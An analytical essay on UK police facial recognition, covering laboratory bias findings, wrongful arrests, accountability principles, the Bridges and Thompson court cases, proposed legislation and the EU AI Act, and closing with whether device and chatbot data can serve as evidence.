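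At the default threshold, the software recognised 91 per cent of Asian volunteers, 89 per cent of white volunteers and 86 per cent of Black volunteers. It did worst with Black women, at 83 per cent, though the gap between them and everyone else narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual cutoff of 0.05). Age made a clearer difference. The software recognised 84 per cent of those under 21 and 93 per cent of those over 42, though the laboratory thought this was partly because taller people had hidden the cadets from the camera on a crowded day.

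Only seven volunteers triggered false alerts at that threshold, and none was white, although white volunteers made 45 per cent of the passes. Mansfield reports that the imbalance was not statistically significant, and police have emphasised this. But seven is too few to show that the software treats everyone alike. If every volunteer had been equally likely to trigger a false alert, the chance that all seven would be Black or Asian is only about 1.5 per cent (0.55⁷). This calculation deserves less weight than a test planned in advance, because the comparison was chosen after the results were known. Still, it is consistent with the results at lower thresholds. At 0.56, 33 volunteers triggered false alerts, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three white, and that difference was significant.

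*Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, a police summary of the results, emphasises that the software has settings at which differences between groups are not significant. Big Brother Watch (2023) emphasises that the report confirms "significant race and sex biases" that the police can mitigate through settings. These descriptions are compatible. The software seems to have more trouble telling Black people apart, but a high threshold keeps this from doing much harm by eliminating nearly all false alerts. This protection lasts only as long as nobody lowers the threshold to catch more suspects.

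The Corsight test reused the four-year-old video of the volunteers' walks and showed the same pattern. At a threshold of 55, three people triggered false alerts, two of them Black and one Asian. At 50, the false positive rate against the full list of 180,000 was 2.67 per cent for Black women and zero for white people. With a more realistic list of 18,000, about one Black woman in 375 would trigger a false alert. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, suggests a rate below one in 1,000, and the National Physical Laboratory judged the system inequitable at 50. A system that falsely flags more people from a group can still be good at recognising the group's wanted members. At 55, Corsight was best at recognising Black men on the watchlist, at 94 per cent, and worst with white men, at 86 per cent.

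### The search that every force uses

Sampson's reply is much weaker for retrospective facial recognition. Only 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live cameras in March 2026, according to POST, but all 43 can search the Police National Database, which combines records from forces across the United Kingdom. The government's *Summary* (2025) of a test of that system says that police and other agencies run about 25,000 face searches a month on some 19 million custody photographs. Cognitec supplies the software.

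The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software with photographs of the same volunteers and a collection of about 180,000 faces. When the right person was in the collection, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. In another 3,914 searches, the person was not in the collection, so the only correct result was no match. The software returned at least one wrong person in 2.7 per cent of these searches at a threshold of 0.8, and in 32.6 per cent at 0.7. These rates varied greatly depending on who was in the photograph.

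| Person in the photograph | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.8 | Searches with a false match, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% |

For men and women together, the false match rate at a threshold of 0.8 was 5.5 per cent for Black people and 0.04 per cent for white people, a ratio of more than 100 to one. The figure for white people probably rests on a single false match, so the exact ratio means little, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. A threshold of 0.9 eliminated false matches but reduced detection to 98 per cent for Asian people, 91 per cent for white people and 87 per cent for Black people.

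The government's summary says the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", which is a generous description. It also says the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's results, a detection rate that high requires a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, so the bias in everyday use is probably at least as large as it was at 0.8. The real database also holds about 100 times as many photographs as the test collection, so each search has many more chances of finding a lookalike.

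False matches usually have the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the searched image, so who in the database is most at risk depends on whom the police are looking for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7, assuming searches followed the pattern of arrests. White men would then make up 29 per cent of the people wrongly ranked first, the largest share of any group, but they account for about 69 per cent of the arrests in its data. Black women would make up 9 per cent of the people wrongly ranked first, but they account for about 1 per cent of arrests.

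The government has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found a range of thresholds at which the software made no mistakes on the same photographs, so its accuracy didn't differ between groups. The result is impressive, but the faces were large and in focus, and faces in pictures from shop cameras often aren't. At a much stricter threshold the differences returned, and the software recognised 95 per cent of Black men but only 90 per cent of Black women.

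The government planned to test the new software in early 2026. But in November the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

American figures show why it matters which product is used. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) warns that false positive rates can differ between groups by a factor of ten or a hundred. It attributes this to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests software from around the world. The best-known source for those numbers is NIST's December 2019 study of 189 algorithms, which is nearly obsolete by Sampson's standard. The study also found that some of the best search algorithms had no detectable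 difference in false positives, so the range is a poor guide to any one product. Yet in 2025 the British laboratory found that software the police were using every day had a difference as large as the worst that NIST reported.

So Sampson's claim fits the NEC live system when the police set the threshold at 0.6 or higher, and the Corsight system at 55 or higher. It doesn't fit the Police National Database, and it may not fit the database's replacement, which has yet to be tested on bad photographs. Sampson was writing in 2024, so neither he nor his critics could have known the Cognitec results, which the government published in December 2025. But the police had been searching faces in the database since 2013, and anyone who cited old evidence of bias during those years was closer to the truth about the database than Sampson allows.

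### From a wrong match to a wrongful arrest

Police rules treat a database match as intelligence, meaning a reason to look further, and not as evidence. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer compares them again, and someone is supposed to find other evidence before the police act. The *Summary* relies heavily on these checks to prevent the software's bias from affecting investigations.

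The inspectors found that the people responsible for the checks often don't know about them. Some investigators did not realise that a match wasn't evidence, and some did too little to confirm one before acting on it. Bot Mutiny reports that in a small number of cases, officers relied on the match so heavily that they took "inappropriate investigative action". Users had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and the laboratory's results are little guide to how well the software handles these. Forces were still holding custody photographs that they should have deleted.

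The best-documented wrongful arrests are American. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, for stealing watches from a shop. A facial recognition search of a poor still from the shop's camera had returned his old driving licence photograph. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft picked him out. Police held Williams for about 30 hours. Three years later, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after another facial recognition search and line-up. Williams and Woodruff are both Black. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States.

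An honest witness is quite likely to pick the software's suspect out of a line-up, because the software has already selected someone who resembles the culprit, so the line-up is weaker confirmation than it looks. Detroit recognised this in its 2024 settlement with Williams, agreeing that its police would not arrest anyone based on a facial recognition result alone or on a line-up that followed directly from one. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2025) doubts that better rules or software would be enough, because he thinks the police have repeatedly shown that they can't be trusted with the technology.

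False alerts from live cameras usually do less damage, because the person is there to explain who they are. The Metropolitan Police says none of its ten false alerts led to an arrest. But a stop can be frightening. Campaigners who watched an early London trial reported that officers held, questioned and fingerprinted a 14-year-old Black boy after a false alert. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime worker, took the Metropolitan Police to court after its cameras misidentified him in 2024.

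### When equal error rates have unequal effects

Even software that made no mistakes could affect some groups much more than others. South Wales Police also use the NEC software for operator-initiated searches, in which an officer photographs the person. In Mansfield's test of such searches, the software ranked the right person first every time, for every group. But Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports that people from ethnic minorities made up 24 per cent of those officers chose to scan in 2025, compared with 7 per cent of the local population and 11 per cent of those arrested. The numbers are small, at 257 adults and 14 children, two of them under ten. The force accepts that the figures raise concerns and is reviewing its approach. Improving the software would not change these figures, because officers decide whom to photograph.

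With live cameras, the police make a similar choice when they decide who goes on the watchlist. A list with more people from one group will produce more correct alerts about that group, more stops, and more false alerts. The false alerts increase because a passer-by is most likely to resemble someone of the same sex and ethnicity. If a list contains 3,000 Black faces and 1,000 Asian ones, a Black passer-by has about three times as many potential lookalikes as an Asian one, even if the software can tell people in both groups apart equally well.

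Mansfield estimated the effect for two imaginary watchlists, keeping the software, the volunteers and the low threshold of 0.56 the same. With a list of 10,000 that matched the pattern of arrests in London, Black women had the highest risk of a false alert, at 1 in 920. With a list of 1,000 that matched arrests in South Wales, white men had the highest risk, at 1 in 32,000. The estimates rest on few false matches and are uncertain.

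Location matters because a camera can misidentify only the people who pass it. If the police send their vans mainly to districts with large Black populations, Black people will receive more of the false alerts even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. A permanent camera increases the risk for people who pass it regularly. Someone who walks past one 500 times a year would have about an 8 per cent chance of a false alert at a rate of 1 in 6,000, or less than 0.2 per cent at the rate the Metropolitan Police reports. The risk also varies from person to person. One of the laboratory's volunteers scored above 0.6 against five different strangers, and the laboratory could not discover why. A person like that who lived near a permanent camera might have to explain themselves to the police repeatedly.

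Eight of the ten people in the Metropolitan Police's false alerts were Black. The force says ten is too few to prove anything about the software, which is fair. But if two in five of the people who passed its cameras were Black, about three times their share of London's population, and each passer-by were equally likely to trigger a false alert, eight or more of the ten would be Black only about once in 80 times. Where the cameras were placed is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the watchlists, the software or both probably contributed. To show which, the force would have to publish the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and an estimate of who walks past its cameras.

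## What accountability requires in law and practice

The Metropolitan Police can largely decide for itself whether to publish the ethnic make-up of its watchlists. Accountability is supposed to remove that kind of discretion. In *AI is coming to policing*, a column for Biometric Update, Sampson writes that accountability is about "people with power using it properly", and later that police accountability has always been more about "having to answer" than having the answer. These ideas differ, because a force that behaved perfectly but never had to explain itself would meet only the first.

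Having to answer is closer to the usual meaning of accountability in political science. In a much-cited 2007 article, the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens described it as a relationship in which an organisation must explain its conduct to someone who can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. If any of these elements is missing, the organisation is at best partly accountable.

Accountability differs from legality. A police force could lawfully scan a street and refuse to explain why it chose that street. In 2022, Sampson told a police conference that surveillance must be "legitimate and accountable, and not just legal", according to IAPP's *UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner calls to include ethical considerations* (2022). Accountability also differs from transparency. The Metropolitan Police disclosed that eight of the ten people in its false alerts were Black, but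 people who read this could not make the force find out why.

Sampson connects accountability more closely with trust, and thinks accountability may become "the ultimate proxy" for public confidence in the police. But people can trust a force that answers to nobody. In the Home Office survey, most people supported police facial recognition even though only a quarter had heard much about it. A force that admits its mistakes may also lose trust for a while.

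Sampson wants more accountability as the stakes rise. He writes that a police chief who uses AI to issue uniforms should answer for it as a council would, but one who uses it to identify people in public should expect much closer questioning. The police should also be ready to answer for not using AI, given the duty he thinks they have. The more they could do with AI, the more they will have to show what they are not doing with it. That is hard because a force can't prove that it doesn't track people between cameras just by saying so, and someone outside the force has to be able to check.

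### The AP4AI principles

In the 2025 chapter, Sampson refers readers to AP4AI (Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence) for a fuller account of accountability. CENTRIC, his research centre at Sheffield Hallam, runs the project with the innovation laboratory of Europol, the European Union's police agency. In 2022 the project published twelve principles for police forces and other security bodies. When he took office, Sampson said he had helped to develop such principles, apparently these ones.

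| Principle | What it asks for, in brief |
|---|---|
| Legality | A lawful basis for every use of AI |
| Universality | Accountability at every stage, from design and supply to use |
| Pluralism | A part in oversight for everyone with a stake, including the people affected |
| Transparency | Clear and accurate information about the system and its use |
| Independence | Overseers who are separate from the users |
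| Commitment to robust evidence | Records good enough to support a judgement |
| Enforceability and redress | Consequences for breaches and a remedy for people harmed |
| Compellability | Power for overseers to demand information, systems and witnesses |
| Explainability | Explanations that their audience can understand |
| Constructiveness | Willingness to engage with criticism |
| Conduct | Professional standards for the people involved |
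| Learning organisation | Changes in response to mistakes and new knowledge |

Legality is only one of the twelve principles, and several of the others would be easy for a police force to endorse. Compellability is more demanding. If it had applied in February 2024, when live cameras near London Bridge misidentified Shaun Thompson, the anti-knife-crime worker, an overseer could have demanded the similarity score and threshold, the reason for each entry on the watchlist, and the assessment the force made before deploying the cameras. The overseer could also have questioned the officers and obtained the supplier's test results, then used this evidence to judge whether the software, the watchlist or the officers were most at fault.

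The surveillance camera commissioner could have asked for these things but had no power to demand them. The ICO can demand information, but only to check compliance with data protection law, and complaints about an officer's behaviour go through a separate system. Thompson went to court. No law requires a police force to adopt the AP4AI principles, so they are also rules without compellability.

### Explaining a match and checking the watchdog

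The book has one essay on explainable AI and another on who watches the watchdogs' AI. The column on accountability is the closest guide to Sampson's views on both. He warns that police who buy technology they can't explain "won't find much comfort in a black box defense", meaning the argument that nobody can see how the machine reached its result.

Explaining facial recognition can mean explaining a particular match or explaining how the system performs. Thompson's match is easy to explain because the software confused him with his brother, and brothers often look alike. Other matches have no simple explanation. The National Physical Laboratory never discovered why the software matched one of its volunteers with five different strangers, and he could not have made sense of the few hundred numbers in a template if the laboratory had printed them out. A person the police stop can still reasonably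 expect to learn that the system produced an alert, how often such alerts are wrong in that setting, and how to complain. The force can provide this information without understanding how the network works internally.

Overseers may need AI as well. Police and other agencies run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, far too many for inspectors to read. Suppose a regulator's software flags 500 of them as suspicious. To learn what the software missed, inspectors would also have to read a random sample of the other 24,500. If they read 200 and found no misuse, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of misuse in that group was below 1.5 per cent (the usual shortcut is 3 ÷ 200). A rate just under that would still mean more than 360 improper searches a month.

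CENTRIC is working with the Metropolitan Police, among others, on software for assessing police AI before forces adopt it. It makes sense to involve the police, who know things about their work that outsiders don't. But a force that helps design the software used to assess its own AI is not independent of that assessment, and the AP4AI principles would require someone else to check the result.

### The Bridges judgment

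The courts have done more than any regulator to make British police explain their use of facial recognition. Ed Bridges, who lived in Cardiff, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice, while he was Christmas shopping in December 2017 and while he was protesting outside an arms fair in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist and the police never stopped him. The High Court dismissed his claim in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal on three of five grounds.

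He won his argument about the quality of the law. An interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law", which means that people must be able to find the rules and foresee roughly how the police will apply them. South Wales Police had published policies, but these allowed the force to put almost anyone of interest on a watchlist and did not limit where it could take the cameras. The judges held that individual officers had "too much discretion" over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

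He also won on data protection. The force had written the impact assessment the law requires, but it wrongly assumed that scanning people did not interfere with their rights, so it did not properly consider how to reduce the risks.

The other successful ground was equality. Public bodies must consider how their actions may affect people of different races and sexes, and the force had never tried to find out whether its software was biased. The supplier would not disclose its training photographs because they were commercially confidential. The court accepted that a company might want to keep them secret but said the force had still not met its duty. It ruled that the police had broken the law by failing to check for bias, though it did not find that the software was biased. The ruling is probably the clearest rejection of the black-box defence in English law.

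Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges thought the effect on him was negligible compared with the possible benefits. He also lost an argument about a policy document that the Data Protection Act 2018 requires, because both deployments took place before the Act came into force.

A force could fix most of the defects the court found by writing better policies and testing its software. The court did not rule that police needed an Act of Parliament or had to give up the technology. Sampson complains in his chapter that many people, including ministers, misunderstood the ruling, but he later misunderstood it himself.

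The government responded by amending the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, which the Home Office first issued in 2013. Under the version in effect since early 2022, chief officers should publish the categories of people they may put on a watchlist and their criteria for choosing places. A court may take a breach of the code into account, but a breach is not in itself an offence or a ground for damages. In his May 2026 column *Certainty vs flexibility*, Sampson recalls telling ministers several times that the code was "incomplete and incoherent", and he thinks it still is.

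### The Thompson and Carlo case

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued in May 2024. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, state that Thompson's brother was on the watchlist and on bail, suspected of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson himself. The officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* adds that the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and that Thompson had shown the officers several identity documents.

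The case had an effect before any judge ruled on it. Within two weeks of the claim, the force asked for time to finish a "thorough and detailed" review of its policy and accepted that parts of the policy were unclear and could look more permissive than it intended. The new policy of September 2024 dropped broad categories that had allowed the force to search for victims, people at risk of harm and associates of other people on the list. In November 2024 Thompson and Carlo amended their claim to challenge the new policy. The next month they dropped their case against the old policy in a settlement under which the force paid Thompson. On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the challenge to the new policy.

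The judges asked the same questions about who and where as the Court of Appeal had in *Bridges*, but this time the police had answers. The policy allows live facial recognition in three situations:

- at hotspots for crime or missing people;
- to protect major events and important sites;
- where intelligence indicates that a particular wanted person is likely to be.

For crime hotspots, the policy allows officers to put five categories of people on a watchlist, linked to types of offence or to court orders. According to Page (2026) in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, the force finds these hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons over London and scoring each one using three years of crime data. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate is in the top quarter for the local police command.

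The claimants objected that the force also relies on "operational experience", which they likened to an officer's hunch. The court took it to mean the force's collective knowledge, applied within set criteria. According to the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), a summary of the ruling, the policy sets limits clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The law doesn't require the policy to remove all discretion.

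That seems right as an answer to the question before the court, but foreseeable rules may still be permissive. Because the force ranks hexagons within each command, a quarter of them will qualify even where there is little crime, and a quarter would still qualify if crime halved everywhere. People can foresee this, but that doesn't help them avoid the cameras.

The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges did not decide whether London needs this much scanning. The claimants also brought no claim under the equality duty, although one had succeeded in *Bridges*. They raised the risk that cameras would be used mainly in ethnic minority districts, but the judges were not persuaded, on the arguments before them, that this made the policy unlawful. Page calls it a missed opportunity. The court accepted that the force may have used the same watchlist in two places,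 although it is meant to draw up a new one for each deployment. But the court held that this concerned how officers applied the policy, which was outside the case. It also declined to speculate about permanent cameras such as those in Croydon.

Thompson wants to appeal. Until someone brings a broader case, the ruling supports the claim that the Metropolitan Police has adequate written rules, but it doesn't show that the force always follows them.

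### What researchers saw on the street

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray have spent more time than almost any other outsiders watching what officers do. Their 2019 report covered six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials, in which the software produced 42 matches that the researchers could assess. Officers in the control room rejected 16 and accepted 26. Their colleagues lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. The software had misidentified 14 of the people stopped, almost two-thirds.

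The human check removed many mistakes, but when officers acted on a match, they were usually wrong. The researchers thought officers tended to presume they should intervene once the system gave an alert. The researchers also found out-of-date entries on the watchlists, including people whose cases the courts had already dealt with.

Fussey and Murray develop this research in their book *Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025). They argue that facial recognition affects how officers form suspicions and deal with the public, and that selective scientific and legal accounts have helped to justify its spread. They introduce the term "compound human rights harm" for its combined effects. Cameras at a demonstration, for instance, may affect marchers' privacy, what they feel able to say, and whether other people come. A court could easily underestimate the total harm if it considers each right separately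 or looks at only one claimant. They propose a framework of "due diligence", which in human rights work generally means looking for likely harms before acting, taking steps to prevent them, and monitoring what happens.

This is hard to reconcile with Sampson's confidence in the police. He writes that British policing comes to AI with a "strong record of accountability" for new technology, citing examples such as breathalysers, DNA profiling and body-worn video. He could fairly object that the trials took place in 2018 and 2019 and that the Metropolitan Police now receives very few false alerts, but better software does not change what officers do when it is wrong. In 2024 the officers who stopped Thompson doubted the match and still demanded his fingerprints, much as one would expect from the earlier research. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found investigators who did not know that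 a database match wasn't evidence.

DNA is also a poor example for Sampson. *The Ryder Review* (2022), the barrister Matthew Ryder's independent legal review for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes the police and the courts as "woefully slow" to recognise how far a large DNA database intruded on the people in it, among whom young Black men were heavily over-represented. British judges, including those in the House of Lords, rejected the early challenges. The law changed only after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008) that the state could not routinely keep the DNA and fingerprints of unconvicted people indefinitely.

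### The custody photographs

Parliament responded to *Marper* with the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which set time limits for keeping DNA and fingerprints. By the following year the authorities had removed more than 1.7 million DNA profiles from the national database. But the Act did not cover photographs of faces.

In June 2012, weeks after the Act became law, the High Court ruled on those photographs in a case two people had brought against the Metropolitan Police. The force had arrested one, a woman, after a dispute with a community support officer who had stopped her cycling on a footpath, and the other, a 12-year-old boy, on suspicion of rape. Prosecutors charged neither of them, but the force insisted on keeping their pictures under a policy that made little distinction between convicted and unconvicted people. The court held that this breached their right to respect for private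 life. It gave the police a reasonable time to revise the policy, "to be measured in months, not years".

More than fourteen years later, police forces still hold photographs that they should have deleted. When Sampson wrote his chapter, the Home Office could not say how many there were, though he reports a belief that there are millions and that some have been added to facial recognition watchlists. A government review in 2017 allowed unconvicted people to ask for deletion, with a presumption that the police would agree, but those people may not know that the police still have their picture.

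The police replied that their database could not delete images in bulk. Sampson calls this reply legally unsound and cites *Catt v United Kingdom* (2019), in which the European Court considered police records about John Catt, a peace campaigner in his nineties. The British government argued that reviewing such records would be too burdensome. The judges answered that a state could not build a database that was hard to edit and then use that difficulty to justify keeping the records.

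The planned technical solution was to modernise the Police National Database, but the government abandoned the attempt because it did not meet acceptable "time, cost and quality standards", according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). The government does expect forces to start using more accurate search software on custody photographs in 2027. This should reduce mistaken matches, but it will also make the unlawfully held pictures more useful to the police.

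The photographs are a difficult case for Sampson's view that the police can use this technology accountably. Judges condemned the practice, a parliamentary committee criticised it and successive commissioners drew attention to it. The police repeatedly had to explain themselves but faced no consequences for continuing. The different outcome for the DNA profiles suggests that a statute with deadlines, and an official to supervise them, can achieve what a court ruling alone did not.

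### The fate of the commissioner's office

In 2021 the government proposed to move the functions of both Sampson's posts, including supervision of the DNA rules, to the ICO. It changed its mind the next year and said it would consider giving the biometrics work to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees phone-tapping and similar powers. Sampson thought this made "far more sense", according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner offers praise, caution after gov's police oversight reversal*. But the government still planned to abolish the camera post, which it considered duplication. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Professor Sampson praises government on a decent job* (2022), he called for "clear bright line principles" so that police use of technology depends on what society accepts as well as what is technically possible.

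The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have ended both posts and the surveillance camera code. According to written evidence published by UK Parliament, nobody had arranged for some of the work to continue. The Home Office had informally suggested that bodies such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission might take it on, but those bodies could hardly prepare for duties that were "not even broadly described anywhere".

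Sampson resigned in 2023 while the bill was still before Parliament. Computing's *UK's biometrics commissioners steps down, signalling missteps* reports that he said Britain appeared to be "moving in the opposite direction" to other leading nations, which were strengthening oversight. The bill then failed because Parliament ran out of time before the 2024 election, and the new government's data legislation did not change the office, which William Webster now holds.

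For three years, the state planned to abolish the only office devoted to police biometrics and cameras while police use of both was growing quickly. An overseer whom ministers can appoint and ignore, and whose office they can abolish, is not very independent of them, however well that person behaves.

### Sampson's case for a statute

As commissioner in 2021, Sampson complained that an Act sets out how the police should take a suspect's boot print but is "silent on the mass capture of facial images" (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, *What we talk about when we talk about biometrics*, 2021). Paul Wiles, his predecessor as biometrics commissioner, had also wanted legislation.

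Sampson's May 2026 column responds to the Thompson ruling. Sir Mark Rowley had welcomed the judgment and warned against over-regulation. Sampson agrees that over-regulation is a danger, but adds that "under-regulation has risks too". He argues that litigation is an expensive and unpredictable way to make policy, and that seeing a police chief in court every few months does little for public confidence, even when the police win.

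Sampson illustrates under-regulation with Hammersmith and Fulham, a London borough that had just announced AI cameras with live facial recognition and aggression alerts. The council planned to "auto-enrol" people onto its watchlists. He asks what that means, which databases the council would use, and whether it might one day use the system to collect council tax or parking charges. The borough shares a police force and a mayor with the rest of London, but a resident who crosses its boundary enters an area with different rules. Sampson concludes that "the rules can't vary with the venue" and that Parliament should write them.

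The history of the DNA profiles supports Sampson. The gaps in the Thompson ruling do too, because judges can decide only the arguments that claimants bring. But he is a little too critical of litigation, since Thompson's claim produced a narrower policy within months, while Parliament was doing nothing.

Legal certainty also has a drawback that Sampson doesn't mention. A claimant can now argue that police rules are too vague to count as law. That argument would disappear if Parliament clearly authorised scanning on every high street. Even if the Act breached human rights, British courts could not strike it down. They could only declare it incompatible with those rights and leave Parliament to decide what to do. A statute would therefore make the police more accountable only if it restricted them or gave someone the power to intervene.

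### The government's proposals

Ministers had already accepted the need for a law. The Home Office consulted from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. Its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) promised a response within 12 weeks, but the response took nearly 38. The Thompson ruling and a large expansion of the technology came in between.

Most of the organisations that replied to the Home Office consultation wanted legislation but disagreed about its purpose. In *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), Big Brother Watch objected that facial recognition had spread through police forces and businesses without any specific law. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted rules based on what a tool does, so that they would also cover software that profiles people or infers things about them. It wanted these rules to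 apply to every public body that enforces the law, including councils and the tax and benefits authorities. The regulator, the ICO, wanted data protection law to remain central (*Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, 2026).

The government announced its plans on 4 November 2026. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), a new statute will give specific powers and obligations to the police and other public bodies. It will also create a single independent overseer, which will take on the existing oversight functions and some new ones. The police will have a legal code of practice and must use independently tested software. Businesses will have a separate code, which would apply to Facewatch, the company Sampson directs.

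The proposed limit on live cameras is weak as it stands. Police use must be intelligence-led and proportionate, which the Home Office explains as using the technology only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". At the Metropolitan Police's recent rate of one alert per 1,500 faces, a street with 15,000 passers-by would contain about ten wanted people, so officers could honestly believe this of nearly any busy place in London. Any effective restriction will therefore have to come mostly from the proportionality requirement, and the government has not yet explained how officers should apply it.

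The new watchdog would be an improvement, because it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. But the government envisages this only in "extreme cases", and the watchdog would have to persuade a judge. The ICO can already order an organisation to stop processing data unlawfully, as it did in 2024 when it told the leisure company Serco to stop using facial recognition to record its employees' attendance. The new body could therefore cover a narrower subject than the ICO and have a slower remedy.

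Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plans but has published questions about them, including whether the watchdog will have enough money, how the code for businesses will be enforced, and who will decide whether a particular technology works and is acceptable. Sampson's three-perspective test also leaves the last question open, and a statute could settle it by naming who decides.

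The framework is due to form part of a Police Reform Bill. The government had not introduced the bill when Webster commented on 17 November, and does not seem to have done so by early December. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the bill would cover law enforcement and limited safeguarding uses in England and Wales. Scotland has its own biometrics commissioner under a 2020 Act. Meanwhile, the government is spending £11 million to triple the number of vans with live cameras.

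### The European Union's rule on live identification

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places since February 2025, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people. They may also use it to counter a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism. Finally, they may use it to look for a suspect in one of 16 listed types of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

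Even then, a member state must pass a law to allow it. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and get permission for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without permission but must ask for it within 24 hours, and if the answer is no, they must stop and delete the data.

The European rule would make a large difference in practice. More than half of the people the Metropolitan Police arrested using live cameras in one year were wanted by the courts, some perhaps only for missing a hearing. The European rule would not allow a search for someone wanted over a minor offence. It might have allowed one for Thompson's brother, since grievous bodily injury is on the list, but a judge or independent authority would first have had to agree that searching for him there was strictly necessary. In London, senior police officers authorise their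 own force's deployments.

Sampson's examples of a groomed child and an armed man on the subway would easily fit the European exceptions. In his chapter he praises the AI Act as a "principles-based" model for regulation, but that is an odd description of this part of the Act. Its list of crimes, minimum sentence and 24-hour deadline are closer to the strict and certain law he asks for in his column.

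The rule has its own gaps. It doesn't apply to national security work, and it covers only live identification, so retrospective searches fall under lighter requirements. Member states can also choose how much to use the exceptions, so the rules may still differ between countries. But a force that wants to use live cameras there needs approval from someone outside the police before it scans the crowd, whereas Thompson had to find a lawyer afterwards.

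## Whether data from devices and chatbots should be used as evidence

Unlike police cameras, which record people in public, speakers, cars, watches and chatbots store much of what people say and do in private. In the book's subtitle, Sampson asks whether a robot has the right to remain silent. In practice, that would mean a right to withhold those records from the police, which a robot doesn't have. It is harder to say whether the people whose words it stores still have any protection.

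### Whom the right to silence protects

Before questioning suspects about an offence, officers in England and Wales must caution them that they need not say anything and that the prosecution may use whatever they do say. Since the mid-1990s, officers have also had to warn suspects that silence may harm their defence, because a court may be suspicious if they later rely on something they did not mention.

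The American warning is named after *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), in which the Supreme Court required police to tell suspects in custody, before interrogating them, that they have a right to remain silent and a right to a lawyer. The right to remain silent comes from the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the state from compelling people to testify against themselves in a criminal case.

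Both warnings are for people whom the state might pressure into confessing. In his December 2024 column, Sampson explains that they do not apply to a robot because self-incrimination requires a crime and a risk of conviction, and a machine can neither testify nor be guilty of anything.

A device owner's right to silence does not cover the device's records. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right not to incriminate oneself does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents that police seize under a warrant. American courts take a similar view of papers that someone wrote voluntarily. People talk to their kitchen speakers voluntarily, so a court could hear those recordings even if the suspect refused to answer police questions.

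Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, British police with the right authorisation can demand the password to a suspect's device, and refusing to give it is a crime. Two defendants argued that this forced them to incriminate themselves, but in 2008 the Court of Appeal largely rejected the argument and compared a password to the key to a locked drawer. American courts disagree about whether the Fifth Amendment protects a passcode.

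### Sampson's three scenarios

Sampson tests the idea of rights for robots with three scenarios. In the first, a court trying a person wants data that a robot holds. He considers whether the robot has a duty to provide it, but decides that something without rights cannot have duties. He prefers to say that the defendant's right to a fair trial extends to the data. This is the most useful part of the column, because it relies on a right that a person already has and avoids the question of what a machine owes. The company that holds the data can also have a legal duty to produce it, whatever the status of the machine.

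Liam Allan's trial for rape collapsed in London in December 2017 after the police belatedly disclosed about 40,000 messages from the complainant's phone, some of which badly undermined the case against him. A rule that kept all personal data out of court would have harmed an innocent man. However, the messages belonged to the complainant, who had her own reasons for wanting them to stay private.

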